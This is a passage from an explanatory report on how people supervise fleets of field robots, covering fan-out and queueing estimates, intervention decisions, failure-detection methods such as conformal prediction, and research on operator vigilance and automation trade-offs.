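Some of the waiting happens in a queue, while the operator is busy with another robot. The rest happens because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that the robot needs help. This second kind of delay can last from seconds to minutes and can occur even when the operator has nothing else to do.

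In the earlier example, a wait of five minutes before the operator attends to the robot would cut the fan-out from five to three.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea in a simulation in which one operator supervised four identical drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes. The operator replanned when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire weapons. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness was the largest cause of waiting. Even in a highly automated version, in which the operator dealt only with exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

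The revised formula is meant as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person can control. It is also partly circular, because waiting time grows with the number of robots. A wait measured with four drones therefore cannot reliably show what would happen with twelve.

Operators also need some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance worsened significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The simple formula assumes they are busy all the time.

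When robots have to queue for help, the harm depends on what each one loses by waiting. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the workload of one person helping ten robots that are learning to handle objects such as a test tube and a brush. Measurements from a single robot suggest that the person would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that these averages don't set an upper limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait. It proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that needs help.

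Pausing is reasonable for a robot at a workbench, which loses only time. A drone drains its battery while it waits, and a search for survivors may be too urgent to pause.

### Ten robots on paper, four underground

MARBLE's five takeovers used 18 of its 176 minutes of robot time. The robots therefore worked for about 31.6 minutes between interventions, and each intervention lasted about 3.6 minutes:

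31.6 ÷ 3.6 + 1 = 9.8

In theory, Riley could have supervised roughly ten robots, but he would have spent the whole hour driving them, with no time to look at the map. Keeping him busy less than 70% of the time would reduce the number to about seven.

Supervising ten robots looks even less realistic because robots must queue for help. The next table uses MARBLE's averages in a standard queueing calculation, which assumes that robots need help at random times, that interventions vary randomly in length, and that the supervisor notices every problem immediately.

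| Robots | Time the supervisor spends driving | Average wait for help | Robots working on their own at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 1.3 min | 3.5 |
| 7 | 65% | 3.6 min | 5.7 |
| 10 | 84% | 7.6 min | 7.4 |

Going from seven robots to ten adds the equivalent of less than two working robots and doubles the average wait to nearly eight minutes, a serious loss in a one-hour search. Riley spent 30% of the hour on takeovers, less than the 40% in the table, because two of his robots entered the course late and two failed before the end.

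The same calculation gives a shorter wait for the forest robots. With ten of them, the wait would average only about half a minute, because each intervention is so short. The supervisor spends more effort switching between robots when interventions are brief and frequent, while robots wait longer for help when interventions are long and rare.

Biggie and colleagues write that they fielded only four robots so their supervisor could keep track of the data. They accepted that a larger fleet might have explored faster, but thought it could leave him less able to deal with a problem on any one robot.

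Besides driving, Riley handled 34 artifact reports. Nobody published how long he spent on each, but at the speeds of CoSTAR's supervisor with the new and old interfaces, all 34 would have taken between 8.5 and 51 minutes. More robots would probably have sent more reports, adding to his work even if he never had to drive the extra robots. He had already missed three artifacts in the data from four robots.

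A more basic problem with using MARBLE's figures this way is that neglect time should end when a robot's performance falls below an acceptable level, but the record shows only when Riley chose to intervene. All five takeovers were precautions or attempts to open up new areas, and the robots could probably have kept working elsewhere without them. The gaps between takeovers also depended on how busy he was with other tasks.

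To measure neglect time properly, researchers would have to define acceptable performance in advance, for example as a certain amount of new ground covered per minute, and then leave the robots alone until they fell below that level. The CSIRO missions without steering come fairly close to this. In Mission 4, the robots stopped finding artifacts after about 13 minutes. A supervisor who cared only about new artifacts might take that as the neglect time for all the robots together, although by then they had few artifacts left to find.

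The average also combines two very different types of robot. Riley spent 17.3 minutes driving the Spots, which operated for 98 minutes in total, and only 45 seconds driving the Huskies, which operated for 78 minutes. The separate fan-outs are less than six for the Spots and more than 100 for the Huskies. Ten Spots would have needed far more help than the average fan-out of ten suggests, while ten Huskies might have needed hardly any but could not have climbed the stairs. The formula works best for identical robots that do independent tasks, but MARBLE deliberately built a team whose robots did different jobs.

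Four robots was a sensible choice, given the many reasons to doubt the figure of ten. One run is not enough to tell whether five or six would have scored more.

### Commanding a swarm

Experiments have mostly found that one person can supervise only a small number of individually controlled robots. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator controlled up to 12 aircraft or up to eight ground vehicles. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), performance in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task plateaued at about eight robots, after which each additional robot helped less. They suspected that where performance plateaued depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 experiments found no plateau in some tasks.

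DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed for many more robots per operator by letting one command direct many vehicles. Suppose an operator needs one minute to send 20 vehicles to surround a building, or three seconds of attention per vehicle. If the tactic keeps the vehicles busy for five minutes, the simple formula gives a fan-out of about 100.

Grouping commands saves work only when the same command suits the whole group. If one vehicle gets caught on a kerb, somebody still has to deal with it individually, and a larger swarm will have more such problems. If each vehicle needed 30 seconds of individual help every hour, a swarm of 100 would need 50 minutes of help every hour.

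One OFFSET team's division of roles suggests that it took this problem seriously. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles that the team developed over five large field experiments. A swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan during the mission, but did not command the swarm directly. A swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, sent them to the vehicles and reported back. The other three roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support personnel.

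Describing this as one person controlling a swarm would be misleading, because someone else worked the interface and others looked after the machines, which let the commander concentrate on the mission. Riley did both the commander's and the operator's jobs for his four robots. A fair comparison would count everyone whose work kept the robots going during the mission.

Swarm size still matters to the operator when commands go to the whole group. In the experiment reported in *From One to Many* (2024), people found the task more difficult when more robots were active, especially in longer interactions, and they also became more emotionally aroused. The researchers suggest that deactivating part of a swarm could help adjust how difficult the task feels. These measures cover only how people experienced the task, so they don't show at what swarm size operators would start to make serious mistakes.

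### What a staffing ratio counts

A company that runs delivery drones or robotaxis can describe its supervision with a single ratio of vehicles to people. This ratio is much easier to understand than fan-out, but a company can calculate several very different ratios for the same fleet. For example, a hypothetical company owns 300 vehicles and has 200 on the road. It employs 40 remote helpers to cover all shifts, with 10 on duty, and has 20 field workers on duty to recover and charge vehicles.

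| What the ratio compares | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|
| Vehicles owned and remote helpers on duty | 30 |
| Vehicles on the road and remote helpers on duty | 20 |
| Vehicles owned and remote helpers employed | 7.5 |
| Vehicles on the road and everyone on duty | 6.7 |

All four ratios are correct. The ratio of vehicles on the road to helpers on duty is closest to fan-out, because it counts only the people and machines working at the same time. The last ratio gives a better idea of how much labour the fleet needs. None of them shows how long a vehicle waits for help, or whether helpers answer questions or drive the vehicles themselves.

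In the forest research missions, the robots walked by themselves 90% of the time, but each mission used two people, a robot operator and a safety operator, for one robot. CSIRO's experiments also used more people than robots, counting the safety observers. These extra people make testing safer, and a commercial operator would hope to do without them. Until one does, a high share of autonomous time is weak evidence of how many people autonomy can save.

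Those people's skills also matter. Huemer and colleagues sorted the forklift's interventions by who could have handled them. An ordinary site worker could have handled most of them, about a quarter needed a trained forklift operator, and one needed an engineer. The worker is on the site anyway and can press a button between other jobs. One engineer could perhaps cover many forklifts, but an engineer has to be available whenever one develops a serious fault.

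Some problems require a person to go to the robot. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) examines this on a simulated farm, where a supervisor leaves the control centre to help weeding robots that have got stuck. The study counts all time away from the centre, including travel, as working time, so the supervisor has to consider where to go next as well as which robot most needs help. A remote supervisor of the ANYmal in the Finnish bog would have had to count the walk through the forest as interaction time.

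One advantage of a large fleet is that its supervisors can share the work. With MARBLE's averages, a robot waits about 80 seconds for help when one supervisor looks after four robots. If two supervisors share eight robots and either can help any of them, the average wait falls to about 25 seconds, although the ratio is still four to one. This assumes that both supervisors can understand any robot's situation equally quickly, which is easier with cars on familiar streets than with robots in an unmapped cave.

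It also assumes that robots get into trouble independently. A storm or a network fault could stop most of a fleet at once. If all 200 of the hypothetical company's vehicles needed two minutes of help at the same time, each of its ten helpers would have 20 vehicles to help, and the last vehicles would wait 38 minutes for help.

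## When should the supervisor step in, and who should notice the need?

An operator can waste attention on a robot that would have recovered by itself, or lose one because nobody saw that it was in trouble. Stepping in is worthwhile when:

expected gain > risk of making things worse + value of what the operator neglects meanwhile

The expected gain is how much better the robot would do with help, multiplied by the chance that the help works. The risk is the chance of doing harm multiplied by the resulting loss, which may be everything a damaged robot would have found in the rest of the mission. The last term depends on what the other robots need and which reports are waiting, so a command that makes sense now may be a mistake five minutes later.

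Setting a waypoint takes a few seconds, so even a modest gain can justify it, but a long manual drive needs a much larger gain to be worthwhile.

### The fog drive as a decision

Riley's ten-minute drive through the fog in the 2021 final shows how the rule works. MARBLE scored 18 points in about 176 minutes of robot time, or roughly 0.1 points per robot-minute. At that rate, the Spot he drove would have scored about one point in ten minutes of exploring elsewhere. The team would have lost about one more point for each other robot that was stuck for the whole drive.

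The drive led to six points, although a table by Biggie and colleagues gives two. Both figures are useful because Riley couldn't know how many artifacts lay beyond the fog. The next table subtracts the losses from each.

| Other three robots during the drive | Net gain if the drive yields 6 points | Net gain if it yields 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| All working | +5 | +1 |
| One stuck throughout | +4 | 0 |
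| All three stuck throughout | +2 | −2 |

Six points would justify the drive whatever happened to the other robots, but two would justify it only if they could manage alone. They apparently could, since the team reports no failure among them during those ten minutes. Biggie and colleagues say Riley could take this opportunity only because the other robots were working without supervision.

Neglect also includes unread data, such as the air vent pictures that reached Riley's computer about two minutes before he started the drive. If he would otherwise have scored that vent, he lost another point by driving, and earning two points from the drive would only have made up for the points he lost.

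The figures in the table also hold only if he was certain to get through. If he had thought his chances were even, six points beyond the fog would have had an expected value of three, or two after subtracting the one point the Spot might have found elsewhere. Two points beyond the fog would have had an expected value of one, for a net gain of zero even with every other robot working. The Spot also had 38 minutes of the mission left, worth about four points at the average rate, so a 10% chance of losing it in the fog would have lowered the expected score by about 0.4 points.

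These estimates are crude because robots don't find artifacts at a steady rate. Nobody can calculate them during a mission, but a supervisor can still consider how much unexplored ground lies beyond the obstacle and whether another robot needs help sooner.

During an intervention, the operator should also keep judging whether the next minute is worth it, regardless of the time already spent. If Riley had limited his failed 200-second attempt on the stairs to one minute, he would have had more than two minutes for the other robots.

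### Novices step in early

The hardest thing to estimate is often what the robot would do without help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied how experience affects this judgement. Its 27 participants, from CSIRO and Monash University, were 11 novices, 11 people with some experience of robotics or AI but not of this simulator, and five experienced people.

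Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel maps, which drew on CSIRO's work in the Subterranean Challenge. The researchers had built a failure into each one:

- In the first, the robot got stuck in a narrow tunnel after an intersection.
- In the second, it hesitated at an intersection, explored a U-turn and got stuck at a dead end.
- In the third, it walked back along a tunnel it already knew instead of entering a shorter, unexplored one.
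- In the fourth, it struggled with a slope, tried again and got stuck near an obstacle.

Participants could intervene once per map by setting a waypoint. The robot's movements up to that point were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour. The simulation stopped when the participant set the waypoint, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

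Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, usually because the robot had stopped, was close to a wall or had returned to a place it had already visited. More experienced participants gave it longer to recover. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time. Even an experienced participant thought afterwards that, on the second map, the robot would probably have corrected itself had they waited longer.

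Most people in every group put the waypoint close to the robot. Experienced participants were more consistent, and they turned the robot away from where it was failing. Novices and intermediates often pointed it in an unhelpful direction, and on the first map they sent it into the narrow tunnel.

The robot covered significantly more ground with help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone. Novices made no significant difference overall, and some of their interventions reduced coverage. On the third map, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made good progress until near the end, when it took the wrong tunnel. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, a kind of error that is much harder to spot than a robot that has stopped.

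Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, experienced participants at 6.8 and intermediates at only 4.2. Eight participants gave no rating, so these averages come from small groups.

The coverage results are less certain than they look. The analysis appears to treat each participant's four decisions as if they came from four different people, which would exaggerate the statistical significance. It also appears to include only one autonomous run per map, which is a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the small experienced group and the limit of one intervention. Participants also watched only one robot, so the study can't show how they would divide their attention among several.

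Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help explicitly. This preference looked strongest among novices, although the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest giving novices more prompts and interrupting experienced operators less. Software would have to judge experience from what operators do rather than from their confidence, since the novices in this study were at least as confident as the experts.

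### How a robot can tell that it needs help

The simplest sign of trouble is lack of progress. For example, software can request help when a robot has moved less than a metre in 30 seconds or has mapped nothing new for two minutes. A longer time limit leaves a stuck robot idle for longer, but a short one produces unnecessary requests when robots pause for good reason, as MARBLE's often did to let a teammate pass.

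Movement alone can be a misleading sign of whether a robot needs help. When a CERBERUS robot kept planning the same route through a gap that was too narrow, a count of rejected plans would have been a better warning. A progress check can also fail when the robot has lost track of its position. MARBLE's fallen Spot had a false corridor on its map, so software that measured progress by newly mapped space could have rated its exploration very highly.

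A robot can also estimate its uncertainty about its next action. One method is to train several versions of the control software on different parts of the training data. If the versions produce very different actions, the situation is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the robot can request help.

However, uncertainty doesn't always mean that a robot needs help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) found this in *Fleet-DAgger*, where real robot arms learned from people to push a small cube across a table. People often had several equally good ways to push it and chose between them arbitrarily, so the software learned to be uncertain about choices that didn't matter. An exploration robot could have the same problem at a junction where both tunnels are worth exploring.

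### How much confidence is enough?

To act on a confidence estimate, a robot needs a threshold below which it asks for help. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this threshold from past cases with known correct answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that choose their actions with a large language model.

In KnowNo, the model generates up to four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence score to each option, and KnowNo keeps every option that passes the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person.

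Here is an invented example with a robot at tunnel junctions. The team has nine past cases, far fewer than it would need in practice. The model's confidence in the right choice in each case was:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

The team wants the options the robot keeps to include the right choice at least 80% of the time, and it calculates the threshold for this in three steps.

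1. Subtract each confidence from 1 to get an error score. The scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. Add 1 to the number of cases and multiply by the target, rounding up if necessary. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the team takes the eighth score, which is 0.70.
3. Subtract that score from 1. The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30.

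For a 90% target, the team would take the ninth score, 0.90, and the robot would keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.10. The two targets lead to different decisions at some junctions.

| Confidence in left, right and turning back | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | Goes left | Goes left |
| 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | Goes left | Asks: left or right? |
| 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | Asks: left or right? | Asks about all three |

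The method works because the score of a new case of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With nine old scores, there are ten possible places for the new one. In eight of them, the new score is no higher than the eighth old score, so the right option passes the threshold.

The 80% is an average over many possible sets of past cases, so the rate from a single set of nine could be lower. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which gave a 99% chance that their set would meet the target. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

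In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which it did not know. KnowNo's target was to complete the task in 75% of trials. It did so in 74%, compared with 38% when the robot never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. Asking that often may be acceptable when a person is standing beside the robot, but it requires close supervision.

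The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. The researchers also tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list. KnowNo still met its target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model. A poor model therefore takes more of the operator's time but doesn't make the robot less reliable.

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones. Statisticians call this assumption "independent and identically distributed", meaning that each case is drawn separately from the same source. If a team collects its cases in dry tunnels and then sends the robot into a foggy cave, the guarantee no longer holds. Even 400 decisions from one cave may be too alike to count as 400 separate cases. A robot's earlier decisions also affect what it encounters later, so for longer tasks KnowNo calibrates on whole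 sequences of decisions, using the lowest confidence in each sequence.

The method also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the surroundings accurately, and that the robot can carry out its choice. In kitchen tests with a mobile robot, KnowNo chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. Similarly, a cave robot could choose the right tunnel with high confidence but slip while entering it.

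### Learning to recognise failure

A third approach is to compare what a robot is doing with examples of the task going well. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) developed a failure detector called FLOAT and tested it on four robot-arm tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. These short, repeatable tabletop tasks are very different from a field mission.

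The researchers started with 50 human demonstrations of each task. The arm's software summarises each camera view as a list of numbers, and FLOAT compares the sequence of these lists with every demonstration. If even the closest demonstration differs by more than is usual for a successful attempt, FLOAT requests help. Because it compares whole sequences, one unusual image is less likely to trigger a request.

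Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% over the four tasks. Accuracy here is the average of how often FLOAT gave a warning during failed attempts and how often it stayed silent during successful ones. In a separate comparison, these rates were 98% and 91% for the marbles, but only 78% and 82% for the mug. The reported average must come from other runs, because with accuracies of about 95% and 80% on these two tasks, the other two would have to average more than 100%.

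A detector based on conformal prediction, also included in the main tests on all four tasks, gave many false alarms. The researchers suspect that the arms' varied starting positions and large workspace violated its assumption that new cases resemble old ones.

ARMADA uses each failure to improve the robot. When FLOAT raises an alarm, the arm moves back to an earlier position, a person resets the objects if necessary, and an operator takes over to show the arm what to do. The researchers then retrain the software on these corrections. From the first to the third round of tests, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 points with Sirius, an earlier system that needs a person to watch the robot constantly.

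Better corrections, rather than FLOAT, seem to explain a large part of this difference, since the robots improved much less when the researchers switched off the return to an earlier position. FLOAT mainly helps by removing the need for someone to watch continuously, so one operator can serve several arms. In a further test, the researchers collected more than twice as much intervention data with three robots as with one in the same time.

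This method would be difficult to apply to field missions. FLOAT needs demonstrations of the same task, but a robot may explore a cave only once. FLOAT can also detect early failures late and flag a slow success as a failure. Finally, someone has to reset the objects after a failure, such as when an arm spills marbles, but nobody can recover a robot that has fallen off a ledge half a kilometre underground.

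Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, reviewed research on robots that handle objects and concluded that intervention triggered by uncertainty was still immature. They distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence, and results that only show what happened in a particular test. KnowNo provides statistical evidence as long as its assumptions hold. FLOAT's results only show how it performed in its tests, so they are weak evidence of how it would work in an unfamiliar place.

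### When a good detector swamps the operator

Even an accurate detector can send far too many requests for help, because robots are working normally most of the time. In a hypothetical example, one person supervises 20 robots, and each checks itself once a minute, making 1,200 checks an hour. Six of those checks happen during a real problem. The detector catches 95% of problems and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy checks.

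| Robot's condition | Checks per hour | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Needs help | 6 | 5.7 |
| Working normally | 1,194 | 59.7 |
| Total | 1,200 | 65.4 |

An alarm sounds every 55 seconds, and fewer than one in eleven is real. If the operator needs 30 seconds to dismiss a false alarm, false alarms take up half of every hour. If each real problem takes about 3.6 minutes, the average length of a takeover in MARBLE, real problems add another 20 minutes per hour. The operator is then busy 84% of the time, well above the 70% at which earlier studies found that performance suffers. Without the false alarms, the operator would be busy 34% of the time.

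Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would leave only about six false alarms an hour, while raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch roughly one extra problem every four hours. A team with a busy operator should usually work on false alarms first, unless missing a problem would be extremely serious.

The team could also require two alarms in a row before interrupting the operator. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to about three an hour and still catch 90% of problems, but a minute later. In practice, errors often have a lasting cause, such as dust on a camera, so the second check would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

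Accuracy per check also means little without the number of checks. If the robots checked themselves every ten seconds at the same error rate, there would be about six times as many false alarms. Yu and colleagues therefore measured how often FLOAT raised no alarm at each step before a failure, as well as over whole attempts. It raised none at 99.3% of steps with the marbles and 96.8% with the mug, so false alarms were nearly five times as frequent per step with the mug.

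### Which robot should get help first?

When several robots ask for help at once, someone has to decide which ones wait. ARMADA handles requests in the order they arrive, which is simple but doesn't account for how serious each problem is.

Hoque and colleagues studied a system called Fleet-DAgger, which gives every robot a priority score and continually updates the ranking. The next free person helps the highest-ranked robot. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free, which avoids unnecessary interventions. Each intervention also has a minimum length, so small changes in the scores don't send people back and forth between robots.

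Their preferred version ranks robots in this order:

1. Robots that are stuck and can't continue without help.
2. Robots that are unsure what to do.
3. Robots that seem likely to get stuck soon.

At first, when the robots still perform badly, the system leaves stuck robots waiting, and people spend their time teaching other robots instead.

The researchers tested this with 100 simulated robots and ten simulated supervisors. The three tasks were walking with a humanoid robot, walking with an ANYmal, and turning a cube in a robot hand. Their ranking achieved more successes per unit of human time than the alternatives, up to 8.8 times as many. In the cube task, though, the robots needed more resets than with the other methods, because the task was so hard that a robot put back to work was likely to drop the cube again.

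The advantage was small in a physical test with four robot arms and two people. The model also assumes that people understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots instantly, which the CERBERUS supervisor could not do in the 2021 final.

The order in which robots get help may also need to change underground. In the simulations, a reset always worked and took a fixed time, so getting stuck only delayed a robot. In a cave, a robot that falls may be lost for the rest of the mission, while one that is safely stuck behind a fence loses only time. A field team should probably help a robot that is about to fall before one that is already stuck.

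In 2013, Zheng and colleagues proposed a scheduling method that ranks mobile robots by how soon each is likely to stop. Suppose one robot will reach an obstacle in three minutes and another in eight, and each needs four minutes of help. If the operator helps the first robot first, neither has to stop, but starting with the second leaves the first standing still for a minute.

Time until stopping doesn't account for the loss a stop would cause. A simple correction, based on the intervention rule, is to divide the loss that help would prevent by the minutes of attention it needs. One minute of help that prevents a fall that would lose three points ranks far above a four-minute drive that would gain one. The estimates will be rough, but the difference is often large enough for them to be useful.

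### Asking and watching

Robots that can request help and the people watching them each miss particular kinds of trouble. The next table compares robots' requests with human observation, using incidents from the 2021 final and the 2026 simulator study.

| Situation | What the robot could report | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| MARBLE's Spot falls in the cave | Nothing, as it had no way to detect a fall | Riley was busy driving another robot |
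| The same Spot loses track of its position earlier | Nothing, as its software did not detect the error | Riley noticed |
| It then gets stuck on a corner | Lack of progress, with a suitable monitor | Riley noticed once he looked at it again |
| An ANYmal is trapped behind a barrier | Lack of progress, but with no link to send it | The supervisor never realised |
| A simulated robot returns along a known tunnel | Probably nothing, as it is still moving | Only a few participants noticed |

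A robot's requests for help are especially valuable when the problem is easy for it to measure, because an automatic monitor can keep checking that robot while the operator attends to others. They are much less useful when the robot's estimate of its position or its measure of progress is wrong. An operator may see the mistake immediately, but only while looking at that robot.

Robots are also unlikely to ask for help when nothing has gone wrong, even if an operator could help them do more. The Spot that Riley drove through the fog already had other unexplored ground to go to, so even a perfect failure detector would not have alerted him. An operator who waited for requests would have left the tunnel section unexplored unless a robot happened to get through by itself.

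Operators who decide for themselves when to step in may do so too readily. The novices in the simulator study often acted before the robot had a chance to recover, and Jiang and colleagues note that Robinson and colleagues also found some interventions to be unnecessary or disadvantageous. Having the robot request help can make operators less tempted to step in early if they trust it to ask when it needs to, but that trust would be misplaced for problems the robot can't detect.

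Software should probably watch for stopped robots, failed hardware and repeated planning errors, while the supervisor looks for missed areas and doubtful decisions. The supervisor should also check each robot occasionally, even if it has sent no request for help. This leaves open how well people can keep checking when little goes wrong.

A request for help also has to get the operator's attention. MARBLE's display announced new artifact reports in large, flashing white text, yet Riley still missed a report of a vent near the end of the run. A request for help should stand out from routine reports and show how long the robot can safely wait and what it will do if nobody answers. With that information, a busy operator could put off the request without investigating it first.

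When a robot is out of contact, software at the base can alert the supervisor instead. Robots often leave radio range during normal exploration, so lost contact alone isn't a useful warning. But a robot with a ten-minute exploration limit should be back in range within about 20 minutes. If it isn't, the software can issue the alert, and the supervisor can send another robot to look for it. CERBERUS gave its robots such limits in the final, so adding this alert would have required little more than a timer.

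## Can someone who mostly watches stay ready to decide?

When software reports that a robot is overdue, the decision falls to someone who may have spent the past hour watching robots that needed nothing. The better the robots work, the less practice their supervisor gets at taking over, and the less the supervisor knows about a robot's situation when it needs help. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in process plants, where designers automated what they could and left people to do the rest.

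Part of the problem is that physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced plant operator reaches a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only monitored a plant for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Staying ready to decide also requires current knowledge of the situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act quickly after a long period of watching gets no such preparation. In a one-hour search like the DARPA final, half an hour of preparation would take up half the mission.

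Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by controlling the plant manually, and that later operators would not have their skills. Robot teams may face the same problem, because a supervisor who starts with better robots will get less practice at rescuing them. The two operators in CSIRO's experiments had each taken part in about 100 earlier runs, presumably many with less capable robots.

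### Vigilance, reliance and awareness

A supervisor can fail to notice a problem, keep trusting a robot that has become unreliable, or see the problem without understanding the situation well enough to act. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not prevent the others.

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something rare. Bainbridge, citing experiments that go back to 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Riley had the opposite problem during his hour in the 2021 final, when he missed artifacts because he had too much to do. Declining vigilance is a danger on quiet missions, and missions become quieter as robots improve.

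Over-reliance means continuing to trust automation after it has stopped working properly. MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which students sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a drifting marker on target. They could hand the sorting to software that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% under a high workload, but the share did not fall after the software failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the software the whole time it was failing.

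The students' low figures also matter, because people can rely too little on automation. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

Even someone who is alert and suitably sceptical can lose situation awareness. In one experiment, an expert system took over part or all of a navigation task and then failed. People tended to be less aware of the situation when more of the task was automated (the correlation was −0.84, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Those who were less aware took longer to make decisions after the failure.

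A supervisor of several robots can lose awareness of one while paying full attention to another. A robot walking at half a metre per second can be 300 metres away after ten minutes, and a supervisor who spent that time driving another robot has to find out what happened on the way.

### The higher the tree, the harder the fall

Researchers have tested whether these problems get worse as automation increases. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when software does more of a given kind of work, or when it moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves results while it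 works but makes them worse when it fails.

The meta-analysis ranked the versions of each system by degree of automation and checked whether people's results rose or fell with it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person takes over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
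| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal operation is the clearest result. Workload fell in six experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two, but the overall drop was not statistically significant. The correlations show only how consistently results changed, so a robot team can't use them to estimate how many seconds or artifacts it would lose in a failure.

The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments that compared software that only analysed information with software that also selected actions. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though the second figure is less certain because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured it. A plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation, and they lose that reason to pay attention when software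 chooses for them.

On this account, how well a supervisor can step in depends heavily on which decisions a field robot makes. Software that marks possible artifacts and leaves the supervisor to judge them only supplies information and analysis. Under directed autonomy, the robots also choose where to go, so the supervisor is more likely to struggle if the software making those choices fails.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes an older assumption that a medium degree of automation gives most of the benefit while keeping people involved. The meta-analysis found no safe middle level, and each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. Not every experiment fits that pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people had better situation awareness when software made the decisions, but recovered less well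 from failures when they had no part in carrying out the actions.

### Doubts from a nuclear control room

Most of the 18 experiments used students and fairly simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020) tested the pattern on licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what was predicted. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

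Wickens and colleagues reply that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. In the simulated plant, a valve failed to close, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Software that helps people manage faults could easily improve their response to a stuck valve.

They also object to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failures. With eight crews in each condition, it could also have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

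These objections weaken the claim that the trade-off disappears in complex work, but they don't show that it occurs there. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should build up knowledge from complex settings instead of predicting from simple tasks. Balfe et al. took a similar approach in *Impact of Automation*, studying expert operators at three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation. They report confirming some of the laboratory findings, which suggests that part of the pattern also holds in complex work.

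Earlier research on cars has produced mixed findings, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found workload similar to that of manual driving.

The valve argument is useful for field robots, which meet both kinds of failure. When fog blocks a tunnel, the problem is in the environment, and the supervisor can still trust most of what is on the screen. When a robot loses track of its position, the map is wrong. A supervisor who handles the first kind of failure well may still be badly prepared for the second.

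### Do a few extra minutes help?

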